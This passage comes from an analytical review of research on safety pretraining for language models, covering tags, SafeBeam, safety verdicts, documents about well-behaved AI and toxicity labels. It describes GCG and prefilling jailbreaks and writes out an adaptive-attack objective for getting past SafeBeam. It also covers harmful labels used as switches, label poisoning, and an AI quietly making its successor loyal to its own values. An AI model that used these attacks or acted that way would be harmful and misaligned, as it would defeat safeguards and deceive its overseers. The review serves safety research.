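The team tested each model at three stages of training. They first gave the base model harmful requests written as unfinished sentences. Then they trained it as an assistant on UltraChat, a collection of about 200,000 ordinary dialogues, and on two collections of safety examples, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. They tested the assistant with harmful requests from four public sets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. Finally, they trained the assistant on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and repeated the requests.

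The last step is an example of *benign fine-tuning*, which a company might do with no bad intentions to adapt a model to its own needs. Earlier research had found that such fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals.

The model pretrained on ordinary web text went through the same safety tuning as the others, except that models pretrained with the tag also received some tagged examples. The experiment therefore measures what safer pretraining adds to normal safety tuning. The table shows attack success rates from the team's chart.

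| Model | After pretraining | After safety tuning | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

In their text, Maini and colleagues compare 44% for the standard base model with 11% for "our safety-pretrained model". The chart shows that the model reaches 11% only with SafeBeam. Ordinary sampling from the safety-pretrained base model should give a rate nearer 29%.

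After safety tuning, all three rates are close to zero, so a developer who stopped testing here would see almost no benefit from safer pretraining. The differences return after the mathematics training. The standard model's rate rises from 1.6% to 38.8%, about 24-fold, although the paper describes it as nearly quadrupling. The paper also calls the increase for safety-pretrained models marginal, which at most fits the rise from 0.0% to 8.3%, not the rise from 0.7% to 23.0%.

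In each row, the last figure is a little below the first. The mathematics training seems to have removed most of the effect of safety tuning and returned each model to roughly where pretraining had left it. This fits the team's view that safety tuning hides harmful behaviour without removing it. The match could be partly coincidental, because the base models completed sentences while the assistants answered requests from other test sets.

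### What each kind of training text contributed

Maini and colleagues added the parts of the pipeline one at a time to find out which ones mattered, and measured the attack success rate after the mathematics training. The last column of this table gives the percentage-point change from the row above.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% | – |
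| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral education added | 20.0% (text) or 23.0% (chart) | −5.1 or −2.1 |
| Tag and SafeBeam added | 8.3% | −11.7 or −14.7 |

The paper gives two figures for moral education. The higher one, 23.0%, is probably right, since it also appears in the chart of the three stages. With either figure, moral education brought the smallest gain of the three additions to the text and rewriting brought the largest, although the team writes that moral education brought the largest.

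The model complied with harmful requests more often when every page with a score above 0 was removed from its training data. Maini and colleagues explain that a model never trained on unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, and adding rewritten pages that cover the sensitive subjects in a safer form did lower the rate. But the rise was only five points, and the team doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so part or all of it could be chance. Their filter was also very strict, removing even pages with mild swearing and many harmless ones. The result is therefore a warning about extreme filtering, but weak evidence about filters that remove only the worst pages.

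The refusal dialogues are the part of the pretraining text most like the safety tuning that follows. A model pretrained on them sees many more refusals in total than the standard model does. Their benefit could come from learning to refuse during pretraining, as the team argues, or just from seeing more refusals. To distinguish these explanations, the team would have had to train the standard model on the same dialogues after pretraining.

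From unchanged web text to the final system, the rate fell by 30.5 points. Using the chart's figure for moral education, the share of the fall that came before the tag is

(38.8 − 23.0) / (38.8 − 8.3) = 15.8 / 30.5 ≈ 52%.

With the 20.0% in the text, the share is 62%. The changes to the text cut the rate by slightly more points (from 39 to 23) than the tag and SafeBeam did (from 23 to 8), but the tag and SafeBeam made the larger proportional cut, by a factor of 2.8 compared with 1.7. The order of the steps may matter too, because the team never tested the tag without the safer text.

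### Whether the tag caused the last drop

The final step changed at least three things at once. The model's pretraining data included the tag, its instruction tuning included tagged examples, and it generated text with SafeBeam.

The 8.3% figure is for the version with SafeBeam, but it is less clear which model the middle row of the first table describes. It appears to be a model without the tag, because its score of 23.0% matches that of the untagged model in the step-by-step comparison. In that case, Maini and colleagues give no result for a tagged model that generates text in the usual way. If it is a tagged model, then adding the tag without SafeBeam made no difference to the score. Either way, the figures provide no evidence that the tag alone makes a model safer.

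SafeBeam could also have lowered the attack success rate for a reason unrelated to the tag. Ordinary sampling picks each word partly at random, while any form of beam search looks for the most probable answer. If a model refuses a certain request in 80 of 100 random samples, sampling gives an attack success rate of 20%, but a search for the most probable answer may produce a refusal every time. The team could have checked this by running ordinary beam search, without the tag filter, on the same model.

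The tagged examples in instruction tuning are a second confound. Maini and colleagues describe them as a small fraction (10%) of tagged answers from WildGuardMix, and kept the rest of the tuning data identical. SafeBeam may work better partly because these examples reinforce the tag's meaning late in training.

The team also tested a model that had tags only in instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, that model had an attack success rate of about 30%, compared with about 8% for the model with tags from the start. They conclude that tags have to be part of pretraining for their effect to last. Korbak and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with much smaller models.

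But the two models seem to differ in more than the timing of the tag. Maini and colleagues write that the 30% model had "standard pretraining", their name for training on unchanged web text. If so, that model also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education, which lower the rate to 23.0% without any tag. On this reading, the results compare as follows.

| Tag in pretraining | Tagged examples in tuning | Unchanged web text | Safer text |
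|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 38.8% | 23.0% |
| no | yes | about 30% | not reported |
| yes | no | not reported | not reported |
| yes | yes | not reported | 8.3%, with SafeBeam |

Adding tags during tuning lowered the rate by about nine points for the model pretrained on unchanged text. The same proportional drop for a model pretrained on the safer text would take its rate from 23.0% to about 18%. The benefit of tagging from the start would then be a drop from 18% to 8%, rather than from 30% to 8%. This is a rough guess, and it assumes that the team used SafeBeam for both models, which they do not state.

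Maini and colleagues tried tagging rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, all with the safer text, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. The paper gives no numbers for this comparison, so it is unclear how much the choice of rate matters.

### Harmless requests and general ability

A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. To check for this, Maini and colleagues took 300 requests from PHTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful or touch on controversial subjects. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into four groups, from helpful compliance to full refusal. The researchers report no loss of helpfulness from safety pretraining, and in a chart caption they describe the safety-pretrained model as more helpful than the standard one on such requests.

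The paper's introduction, however, concedes "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" and refers readers to the results section, which reports no such impact. The concession may come from an earlier draft or may concern SafeBeam. The chart compares only standard and safety pretraining, so the configuration with SafeBeam, which had the lowest attack success rate, has no over-refusal result.

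The evidence on general ability has the same gap. The team's benchmark table covers four models:

| Pretraining text | Average of nine benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 42.8% | 7.0% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 42.7% | 5.7% |
| Rewritten pages added | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Refusals and moral education added | 42.9% | 4.7% |

The averages hardly differ, although the last model's mathematics score is a third lower than the standard model's. None of the four rows includes the tag. The abstract reports an attack success rate of 8.4% with "no performance degradation", but the safety result comes from one configuration and the benchmark results come from others.

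### Starting the safety measures later

Nine months later, Sam and colleagues asked when during pretraining the safety measures should begin. They used the same model size, 600 billion training tokens and modified datasets. One model had the measures from the first token. Two others trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, before the team added the rewritten pages, refusals and tagged text. A fourth trained on safe pages throughout. Each run took about a week on 32 Nvidia H100 processors.

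The team generated answers from these models both by ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam. This helps separate the effects of training from those of search, which Maini and colleagues had not done. The results depend strongly on the method, as this table of the safest starting points shows. GCG, in the last row, is an algorithm that searches for a string to add to a harmful request so that the model begins its answer with "Sure".

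| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | about 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues write in their abstract that introducing safety measures earlier generally produces more robust models. This holds in three of the four tests with SafeBeam, but with ordinary sampling, a model does better if it first trains on safe pages for a while. The effects are clearest after the mathematics training, as they were for SafeLM.

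A later start also means less exposure to the safety measures, which covered 600 billion tokens of training in the first model, 480 billion in the second, 240 billion in the third and none in the fourth. Where an early start beat a late one, the greater exposure may have been the reason. But under ordinary sampling, the model that introduced the measures 20% of the way through training did better than the one that had them from the beginning, despite seeing less safety data. Greater exposure cannot explain that result.

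One possible reason is that tagging leaves harmful passages word for word, while the rewriting and refusal steps replace them with safer ones. A model that trains on tagged text from the start gets the most practice at predicting both harmful passages and the tag. SafeBeam can use the model's ability to predict the tag to suppress harmful text, but ordinary sampling cannot. NVIDIA's labelled models similarly depended on the label in the prompt.

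With SafeBeam, the model that had tags from the start of pretraining resisted GCG attacks less well than the models whose tags started 20% or 60% of the way through. Sam and colleagues call this surprising and do not have a tested explanation. The attack was optimized only to elicit the opening word "Sure", not to keep the tag's probability low, so it did not target SafeBeam itself.

The charts show how much the results varied across five sets of answers generated with ordinary sampling. SafeBeam involves no chance, so its results have no such range. The charts don't show how much either method's results would change if the team trained the models again, which would have taken a week per run.

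### What tags changed inside the model

Sam and colleagues also trained models with the rewritten pages and refusals but without tags, which allows a more direct comparison between the effects of the tags and those of the content. They used this comparison to study how models represent harmful text internally.

For this they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, at the last token of each of 500 safe and 500 harmful web pages. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations, to tell the two groups apart. Its score on new pages is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful page above a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

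An early start improved the separation slightly without tags and more with them, and the model with tags from the first token had the highest score. The differences are small in absolute terms. In the middle layer of the base models, for example, all the scores lie roughly between 0.66 and 0.71. Even the best of these models is far from separating harmful and safe text cleanly, at least when measured with so simple a probe.

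Training with tags would also be expected to improve a model's score. Next-token probabilities are computed from the final layer, so predicting the tag requires an estimate of harm there, and the probe tests for the same information in that layer. The harm scores that define the probe's two groups also come from the same rubric as the scores used for tagging. The experiment therefore confirms that the model learned what the tags mean, but it doesn't establish that the model will refuse more often as a result.

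The team filled one gap left by the SafeLM paper by testing helpfulness on harmless requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Under ordinary sampling, models complied slightly more often when safety measures started early. With SafeBeam, which adds further safety, an early start led to somewhat more refusals, although more of the remaining answers were helpful. The abstract's statement that early measures cause no increase in over-refusal therefore applies only to ordinary sampling.

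### A safety verdict after every passage

In June 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues at Tsinghua University published *Beyond Safe Data*, which describes a different way to put labels into pretraining text. They divide each document into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each passage either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm, and a program inserts the label after the passage. After an "Unsafe" label, the program also inserts the token that marks the end of a text, so that the model learns to stop there.

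The Tsinghua model writes the verdicts itself as it generates an answer and can stop after judging the text unsafe, so it doesn't need the special search procedure that SafeLM's tag requires. To make sure the model kept writing verdicts after instruction tuning, the team added them to the instruction-tuning data too, including one on the user's request at the start of each answer.

They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with and without verdicts, and compared them with SafeLM. All three refused nearly all plain harmful requests. They then tried GCG and *prefilling*, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is". The model with verdicts had the lowest attack success rate in all of these tests. It also did better than the model without verdicts after further training on harmless or harmful data.

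Like SafeLM's experiments, this comparison does not isolate the effect of labels in pretraining, because the model with verdicts had them in both pretraining and instruction tuning, and the baseline had them in neither. The comparison with SafeLM is even less controlled, since the assistant that Locus Lab released had six times as much pretraining text, different instruction tuning and probably no tag. The result therefore does not show that regular verdicts work better than SafeLM's scattered tags.

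Li, Tang and colleagues also built an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects, so that they could control exactly what a model learned. A user may ask what a drug does, even if the effect is dangerous, but the model must not reveal which drug would cause a given harm. The team trained small models, with 135 million parameters, on several versions of this world. The attack success rates in the table are for prefilling and for further training on harmless data.

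| Treatment of the training text | Prefilling | After harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Dangerous answers rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Dangerous answers removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The model in the first row was trained on text saying that drug B leads to heart failure, but never on text saying that heart failure "can be caused by drug B", and it could still infer the reverse. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from about 73% to 54%. With verdicts, accuracy stayed at 75%.

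Rewriting did worse than removal here but better in the SafeLM experiments, probably because the two tested different kinds of harm. In the artificial world the danger is a fact, and a rewritten passage with a warning still states it. SafeLM's tests mostly measure how readily a model complies with harmful requests, and explaining the harm may well make it comply less. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar distinction between precise knowledge and general propensities.

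Of the comparisons in these studies, the one between the first and third rows comes closest to testing labels with the content held constant. The verdicts made a large difference, although some of it may again come from the matching instruction tuning. The experiment's world is also far simpler than the web, and its definition of harm leaves no ambiguous cases for the classifier.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

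Web pages contain many stories and articles in which an AI deceives people or seizes power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested, without labelling the text, whether a model might learn from these how an AI is supposed to behave. The team, which was led by the research group Geodesic Research and included O'Brien, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and one on text from which the team had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a difficult choice and act badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

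These documents take the form of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and so on. Language models wrote about 15 million of them. They carry no tag, and the training formula is the usual one.

The test consists of 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, the model designs its own successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The *misalignment score* is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the bad action. The team wrote artificial documents for 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503 to test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

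| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Each scenario that wasn't held out had on average about 2,800 documents describing the right choice in a similar situation, so a model could do well on those scenarios by memorizing the documents. The fall from 40% to 6% on the held-out scenarios, which had no such documents, suggests that the model learned something more general, although the same language model generated both groups of questions in the same format.

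Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action in 34% of scenarios, and the model given good examples did so in 9%. By contrast, SafeLM's advantage had almost vanished after safety tuning and reappeared only after the mathematics training. The difference may be due to the subject of the safety examples, which mostly concern toxic language and dangerous requests, as SafeLM's tests do, and have little to do with deception or the pursuit of power.

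The good examples also worked when added only late in training. After post-training, the score was 13.2% for a model given them throughout pretraining and 15.2% for one given them only in the last 1% of its training. The late version used about 500 million tokens of artificial text, a tenth as much as the other. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model instead of training a new one. By contrast, Sam and colleagues' results support the advice to start tagging at the first token when SafeBeam is in use.

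Scores on seven benchmarks of general ability fell by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points. The team could not afford to train each model more than once, so some of that drop may be random. They also found that the good examples did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in general.

This result and the SafeLM comparison, in which safer text accounted for more than half of the fall in attack success, are good evidence that content alone can achieve much of what developers hope to get from labels. However, the two studies measure different things. A model that makes the right choice in a two-option question about its successor might still write insults or explain how to commit fraud. Tice and colleagues did not train a model with both good examples and tags, so it is unknown whether tags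 would have lowered the 9% further.

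## What the developers did not measure

No developer has published a full set of safety tests for any labelled model. Each team tested mainly what it hoped to improve, so the gaps differ. A dash in the table means that the documents cited for that model report no such test. The PaLM 2 row relies on Google's product page and Synced's press summary.

| Developer | Labels tested with all else equal | People rated the output | Harmful label put in the prompt | Attacks | Safety after further training |
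|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhumoye and colleagues | yes, up to 8.3B parameters | – | – | – | – |
| Korbak and colleagues | yes, 124M parameters | – | no figures | automated adversary, ten rounds | – |
| Google, PaLM 2 | experiments mentioned, no figures | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | – | yes, for the whole model | – | yes, for the whole model | – |
| Maini and colleagues | no, several changes at once | – | – | – | school mathematics |
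| Sam and colleagues | only for internal activations | – | – | GCG, not aimed at the tag | school mathematics |
| Li, Tang and colleagues | only in an artificial world | – | – | GCG and prefilling | harmless and harmful data |

### Labels in a production model

None of the public Gemini documents cited here reports a comparison of runs with and without conditional pretraining. For a model of Gemini's size, such a comparison would mean paying for pretraining twice.

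Google could also run a test that needs no training, by comparing the finished model's answers to prompts with and without the harmless label in front. This would show whether the label still works after post-training, but not whether training with labels makes a model safer when the label is absent. NVIDIA's results with and without the label in the prompt show that these two effects can be very different.

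### A filter as strict as the label

NVIDIA did not test a filter as strict as its harmless INST label, which stood for text with a Perspective score below 0.1. An older DeepMind experiment partly fills this gap. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed every document scoring above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 from web text and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the rest. The table's middle columns give toxicity probabilities, and the last gives accuracy at predicting the final word of a passage.

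| Highest score allowed | Documents left | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | Last-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 34.9% |

About three-quarters of the prompts in the full test are harmless. When the results are weighted to match that share, the cut-off of 0.1 lowered toxicity probability by 47% and the cut-off of 0.05 lowered it by 58%. INST with its label lowered it by 61%. The two studies used different training text, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a strict enough filter can reduce toxicity almost as much as the label.

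The filter made the model much worse at predicting last words. With the strictest cut-off, it was less accurate than an ordinary model less than a third of its size, which scored 41.9%. NVIDIA's benchmark results can't show whether the label has a similar effect, because the prompts didn't include the label. A fair comparison would repeat the last-word test with the label in the prompt.

### What a toxicity score measures

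Welbl and colleagues also checked Perspective's scores against human ratings, with at least three annotators rating each of 300 texts per model. The human ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the filters and other interventions did reduce toxicity. But annotators judged far fewer of the texts scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores suggested, and the gap widened as the interventions became stronger. With the strongest interventions, annotators judged most of these high-scoring texts not to be toxic.

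Some false alarms came from the mere mention of a group. Among texts that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the ordinary model and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. One of the researchers read 50 examples and judged 34% toxic, 32% false alarms and the rest unclear.

Prabhumoye and colleagues reported only Perspective scores for toxicity, and justified this by citing a correlation of 0.97 between Perspective and human ratings. The figure comes from an earlier NVIDIA study, *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, in which Wang, Ping and colleagues tested 19 models on 300 prompts each. For each prompt, five people rated the continuation that Perspective had scored as the most toxic of 25. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each model and compared the 19 averages with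 Perspective's.

Welbl's team instead correlated the scores of single texts, and found a correlation of 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.30 for the one with the strictest training filter. Both results can be right, because errors on single texts tend to cancel out in an average. If Perspective overrates 50 texts and underrates 50 others by the same amount, its average for all 100 is correct.

NVIDIA's claim about INST concerns averages, so the 0.97 supports it. However, none of the 19 models was trained with labels. The annotators also saw only the text that Perspective had picked as the worst, so they could recognise false alarms but had little chance of finding abuse that Perspective had missed. Missed abuse is a particular problem when training with labels. If Perspective gives a politely worded slander a score of 0.05, the slander enters the training data labelled as harmless, and the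 model learns to write such things when the operator asks for harmless text.

The true effect of INST could therefore be larger than 61% if some of the remaining high scores are false alarms, or smaller if some abuse went undetected. Human ratings of a random sample of the labelled model's output would help settle this.

The measured benefit of a filter also depends heavily on the details of the test. Welbl's team noticed that the usual limit of 20 tokens can cut off the last word, leaving a fragment such as "ass" that sets off the classifier. When they allowed up to 100 tokens and ended each text at a full sentence, the measured benefit of the 0.1 filter on harmless prompts rose from 55% to 84%.

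Perspective has also changed over time. NVIDIA's ordinary model with 357 million parameters had a toxicity probability of 58% in the 2022 study, while an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same collection of text, had 35 or 36% in the 2023 study. Both teams warn that updates to Perspective can shift its scores, although differences in training or sampling may also have contributed. This drop, which is as large as the effect of the INST label, makes absolute figures from different years nearly useless for comparison, though it doesn't invalidate comparisons within one study. After Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to use it to repeat these measurements.

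SafeLM's harm scores have been checked even less against human judgement, since Maini and colleagues tested their classifiers against GPT-4o-mini. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Welbl's annotators agreed only moderately, and the instructions left them unsure how to rate sarcasm, quotations of abuse, neutral reports of war and articles on sexual health.

### Writing by and about minorities

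Perspective's errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Among tweets that Welbl and colleagues used, it gave a score above 0.5 to 27.9% of those in African-American English and 15.4% of those in what they call White-aligned English. When they used such tweets as prompts, Perspective rated the ordinary model's continuations as clearly more toxic after the African-American English tweets, but people who rated samples of the continuations found almost no difference.

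Filtering by these scores made the models worse at predicting text from and about every group the team examined. The loss rose more for African-American English than for the comparison dialect, and more for sentences about actresses than about male actors. Among ethnic groups, it rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans. Wang, Ping and colleagues found a milder pattern when they further trained a model on its own least toxic output. Its predictions worsened no more for text about women than for text about men, but they again worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans.

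Labelling should only partly reduce the damage, because wrongly flagged writing still appears less often under the harmless label. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective is biased against marginalised communities, but do not report how well their labelled models handle text by or about these communities.

Measuring the loss with the harmless label in the prompt would be a start, but a small rise in loss can conceal a large change in what a model writes. Suppose that articles about mosques are ten times rarer under the harmless label than in the data as a whole, and that the model has learned this exactly and otherwise predicts them just as well. The loss for a whole article then rises by ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Spread over an article of 500 tokens, that is less than 0.005 per token, which few developers would notice. Welbl's team prove a similar limit for filters that reject a model's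 finished texts. If such a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token by no more than

−(ln ε) / n

for a text of n tokens. Developers would therefore also have to count how often a labelled model mentions different groups, and in what way.

### The harmful label as a switch

One of the harmful INST labels used by Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA was "This is a toxic post. Post:", but in their tests they put only the harmless label in front of prompts. Gehman and colleagues had likewise tested only the harmless one of their two tokens in 2020. Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that the harmful label would make the model generate toxic text, but they give no figure for how much.

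Judging the danger requires knowing how much the label adds to what an attacker can already do. In tests by Wang, Ping and colleagues, ordinary models of every size produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for about nine out of ten toxic prompts. Anyone with a model's weights can also train it further on abuse. The same team did this with 150,000 toxic documents to make the toxic model that the steering method DExperts requires. For plain insults, then, a harmful label probably makes abuse easier to produce more than it makes new abuse possible.

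The added risk could be greater where the label covers more serious material. SafeLM's tag occurs only in text that the pipeline classifies as harmful, which can include instructions for illegal acts. An attacker might type the tag into a request so that a model that has learned this pattern predicts harmful text around it. Maini and colleagues do not report testing this.

The form of the label also affects who can use it. A company that hosts a model can delete a special token from users' messages, but it cannot easily block a plain-English label, because any user can type the same sentence or a close paraphrase. A user might add "This is a toxic post" after the operator's label marking the text as harmless. The NVIDIA models would hardly ever have seen contradictory labels in training, and the team did not test which one the models would follow.

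There is little evidence that users have invoked a harmful mode in practice, but they have had few opportunities. Google keeps Gemini's weights private, and the finished SafeLM models on Hugging Face were probably trained without the tag. The closest thing to a public demonstration came from Rallio, who set a LAION prototype's tags to make the chatbot very unhelpful.

### Attacks and later training

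Google DeepMind says the main risks for Gemini 3 Pro are jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and a possible decline in safety over long conversations. It reports that the model resists jailbreaks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro but says the problem remains unsolved. It doesn't attribute any of the improvement to conditional pretraining.

Maini and colleagues justify their approach partly by the weakness of ordinary safety training against adversarial prompts. Yet their main tests use plain harmful requests, and the only stress they apply is further training on school mathematics. Their follow-up work with Sam and colleagues added the GCG attack, which pushes a model to begin its answer with "Sure" but ignores the tag. An *adaptive* attack, one designed with the defence in mind, would also try to keep the tag improbable. It could search for the string s that minimises

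−log p("Sure" | request, s) + λ · p(tag | request, s, "Sure"),

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about the tag. Because SafeBeam only compares candidates with one another, the attacker would not even need to bring the probability close to zero. The harmful continuation would only have to rank in the safer half. A defence often looks stronger before someone attacks it in this way, so SafeBeam's low attack success rates may be too optimistic.

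The automated adversary that Korbak and colleagues used came closer to an adaptive test, but it could not remove the "good" token. An attacker with the weights could remove it, or change what the tokens mean with a small amount of further training. Li, Tang and colleagues tested further training on harmful data, but their model was also trained to give verdicts during instruction tuning, so the result may not apply to labels used only in pretraining.

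None of the experiments tested whether a label still affects a model's output after long reinforcement learning. The SafeLM team took precautions to keep instruction tuning from weakening the tag, and reinforcement learning could weaken it more. It rewards a model for the answers it writes, and if no label appears during this stage, nothing in the reward preserves the label's meaning. However, reinforcement learning barely changed the safety properties that Google DeepMind's interpretability team measured in Gemini. A developer could test whether the label keeps its effect, with little extra compute, by comparing the model's output with and without the label at several points during reinforcement learning.

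### Deception and the conduct of agents

If a model lied politely to a user, the lie would get a low toxicity score, and tests with harmful requests would not reveal it unless the tester had asked for the lie. Some of SafeLM's refusal dialogues concern requests for help with fraud and disinformation, but a model that refuses such requests could still lie to users.

Agents raise a further difficulty because the harm may lie in an action rather than in the wording. For example, the command an agent uses to delete a customer's files also appears in many harmless manuals, so a classifier that processes one passage at a time has no basis for flagging it.

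Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for abilities that a deceptive agent would need. The model solved three of 11 challenges on situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and one of four on stealth. Google considers these results below its threshold for concern. The tests measured the whole model's abilities, not its tendencies or the contribution of labels. Tice and colleagues measured tendencies more directly, but did not label any text.

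Developers could in principle label deceptive text too, if they had a classifier that recognised it. But Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A label based on such a screen would mark this data as harmless, which may be worse than no label. INST labelled about 31% of all samples harmless. If one sample in 10,000 were of this deceptive kind and all of them scored below 0.1, an operator who asked for harmless text would be asking for a mixture in which such samples were about three times as common as in the full dataset. NVIDIA's standard filter would have raised their share by only about 4%.

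### Why developers publish so little

Expense and the strain on annotators explain some of the gaps. A matched comparison needs an extra pretraining run, and human ratings need people who are willing to read abuse. When Welbl and colleagues surveyed their annotators, about 30% said that the work harmed their well-being much more than similar tasks without toxic text, and another 32% said a bit more. Automatic scores spare people this work, which is a good reason to use them for routine testing, but human ratings of a few hundred texts would be enough to check them.

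Companies may also have commercial reasons to say little. Publishing a data recipe that works would help competitors, and a developer who finds that labels make no difference gains little by announcing it. These are guesses, since Google has not explained why it says so little about conditional pretraining.

Google has given security reasons for withholding details of its training data in general. It told Stanford CRFM that such details could help people carry out privacy attacks, which try to recover personal information from a model, and *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants text for a model to learn from. Google also declined a request for the size of its data, without giving a reason.

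The concern about poisoning is a reasonable ground for Google to keep the wording of its labels, the classifier and the cut-off secret. Someone who knew the exact wording of the label for harmless text could publish web pages that put it in front of abuse. If enough of those pages entered the training data, the label would lose some of its meaning. Someone who knew the classifier and the cut-off could write harmful text that scored just below the cut-off. But the concern does not justify withholding the size of the effect, because knowing whether, or by how much, labels had reduced policy violations would not help anyone poison the training data.
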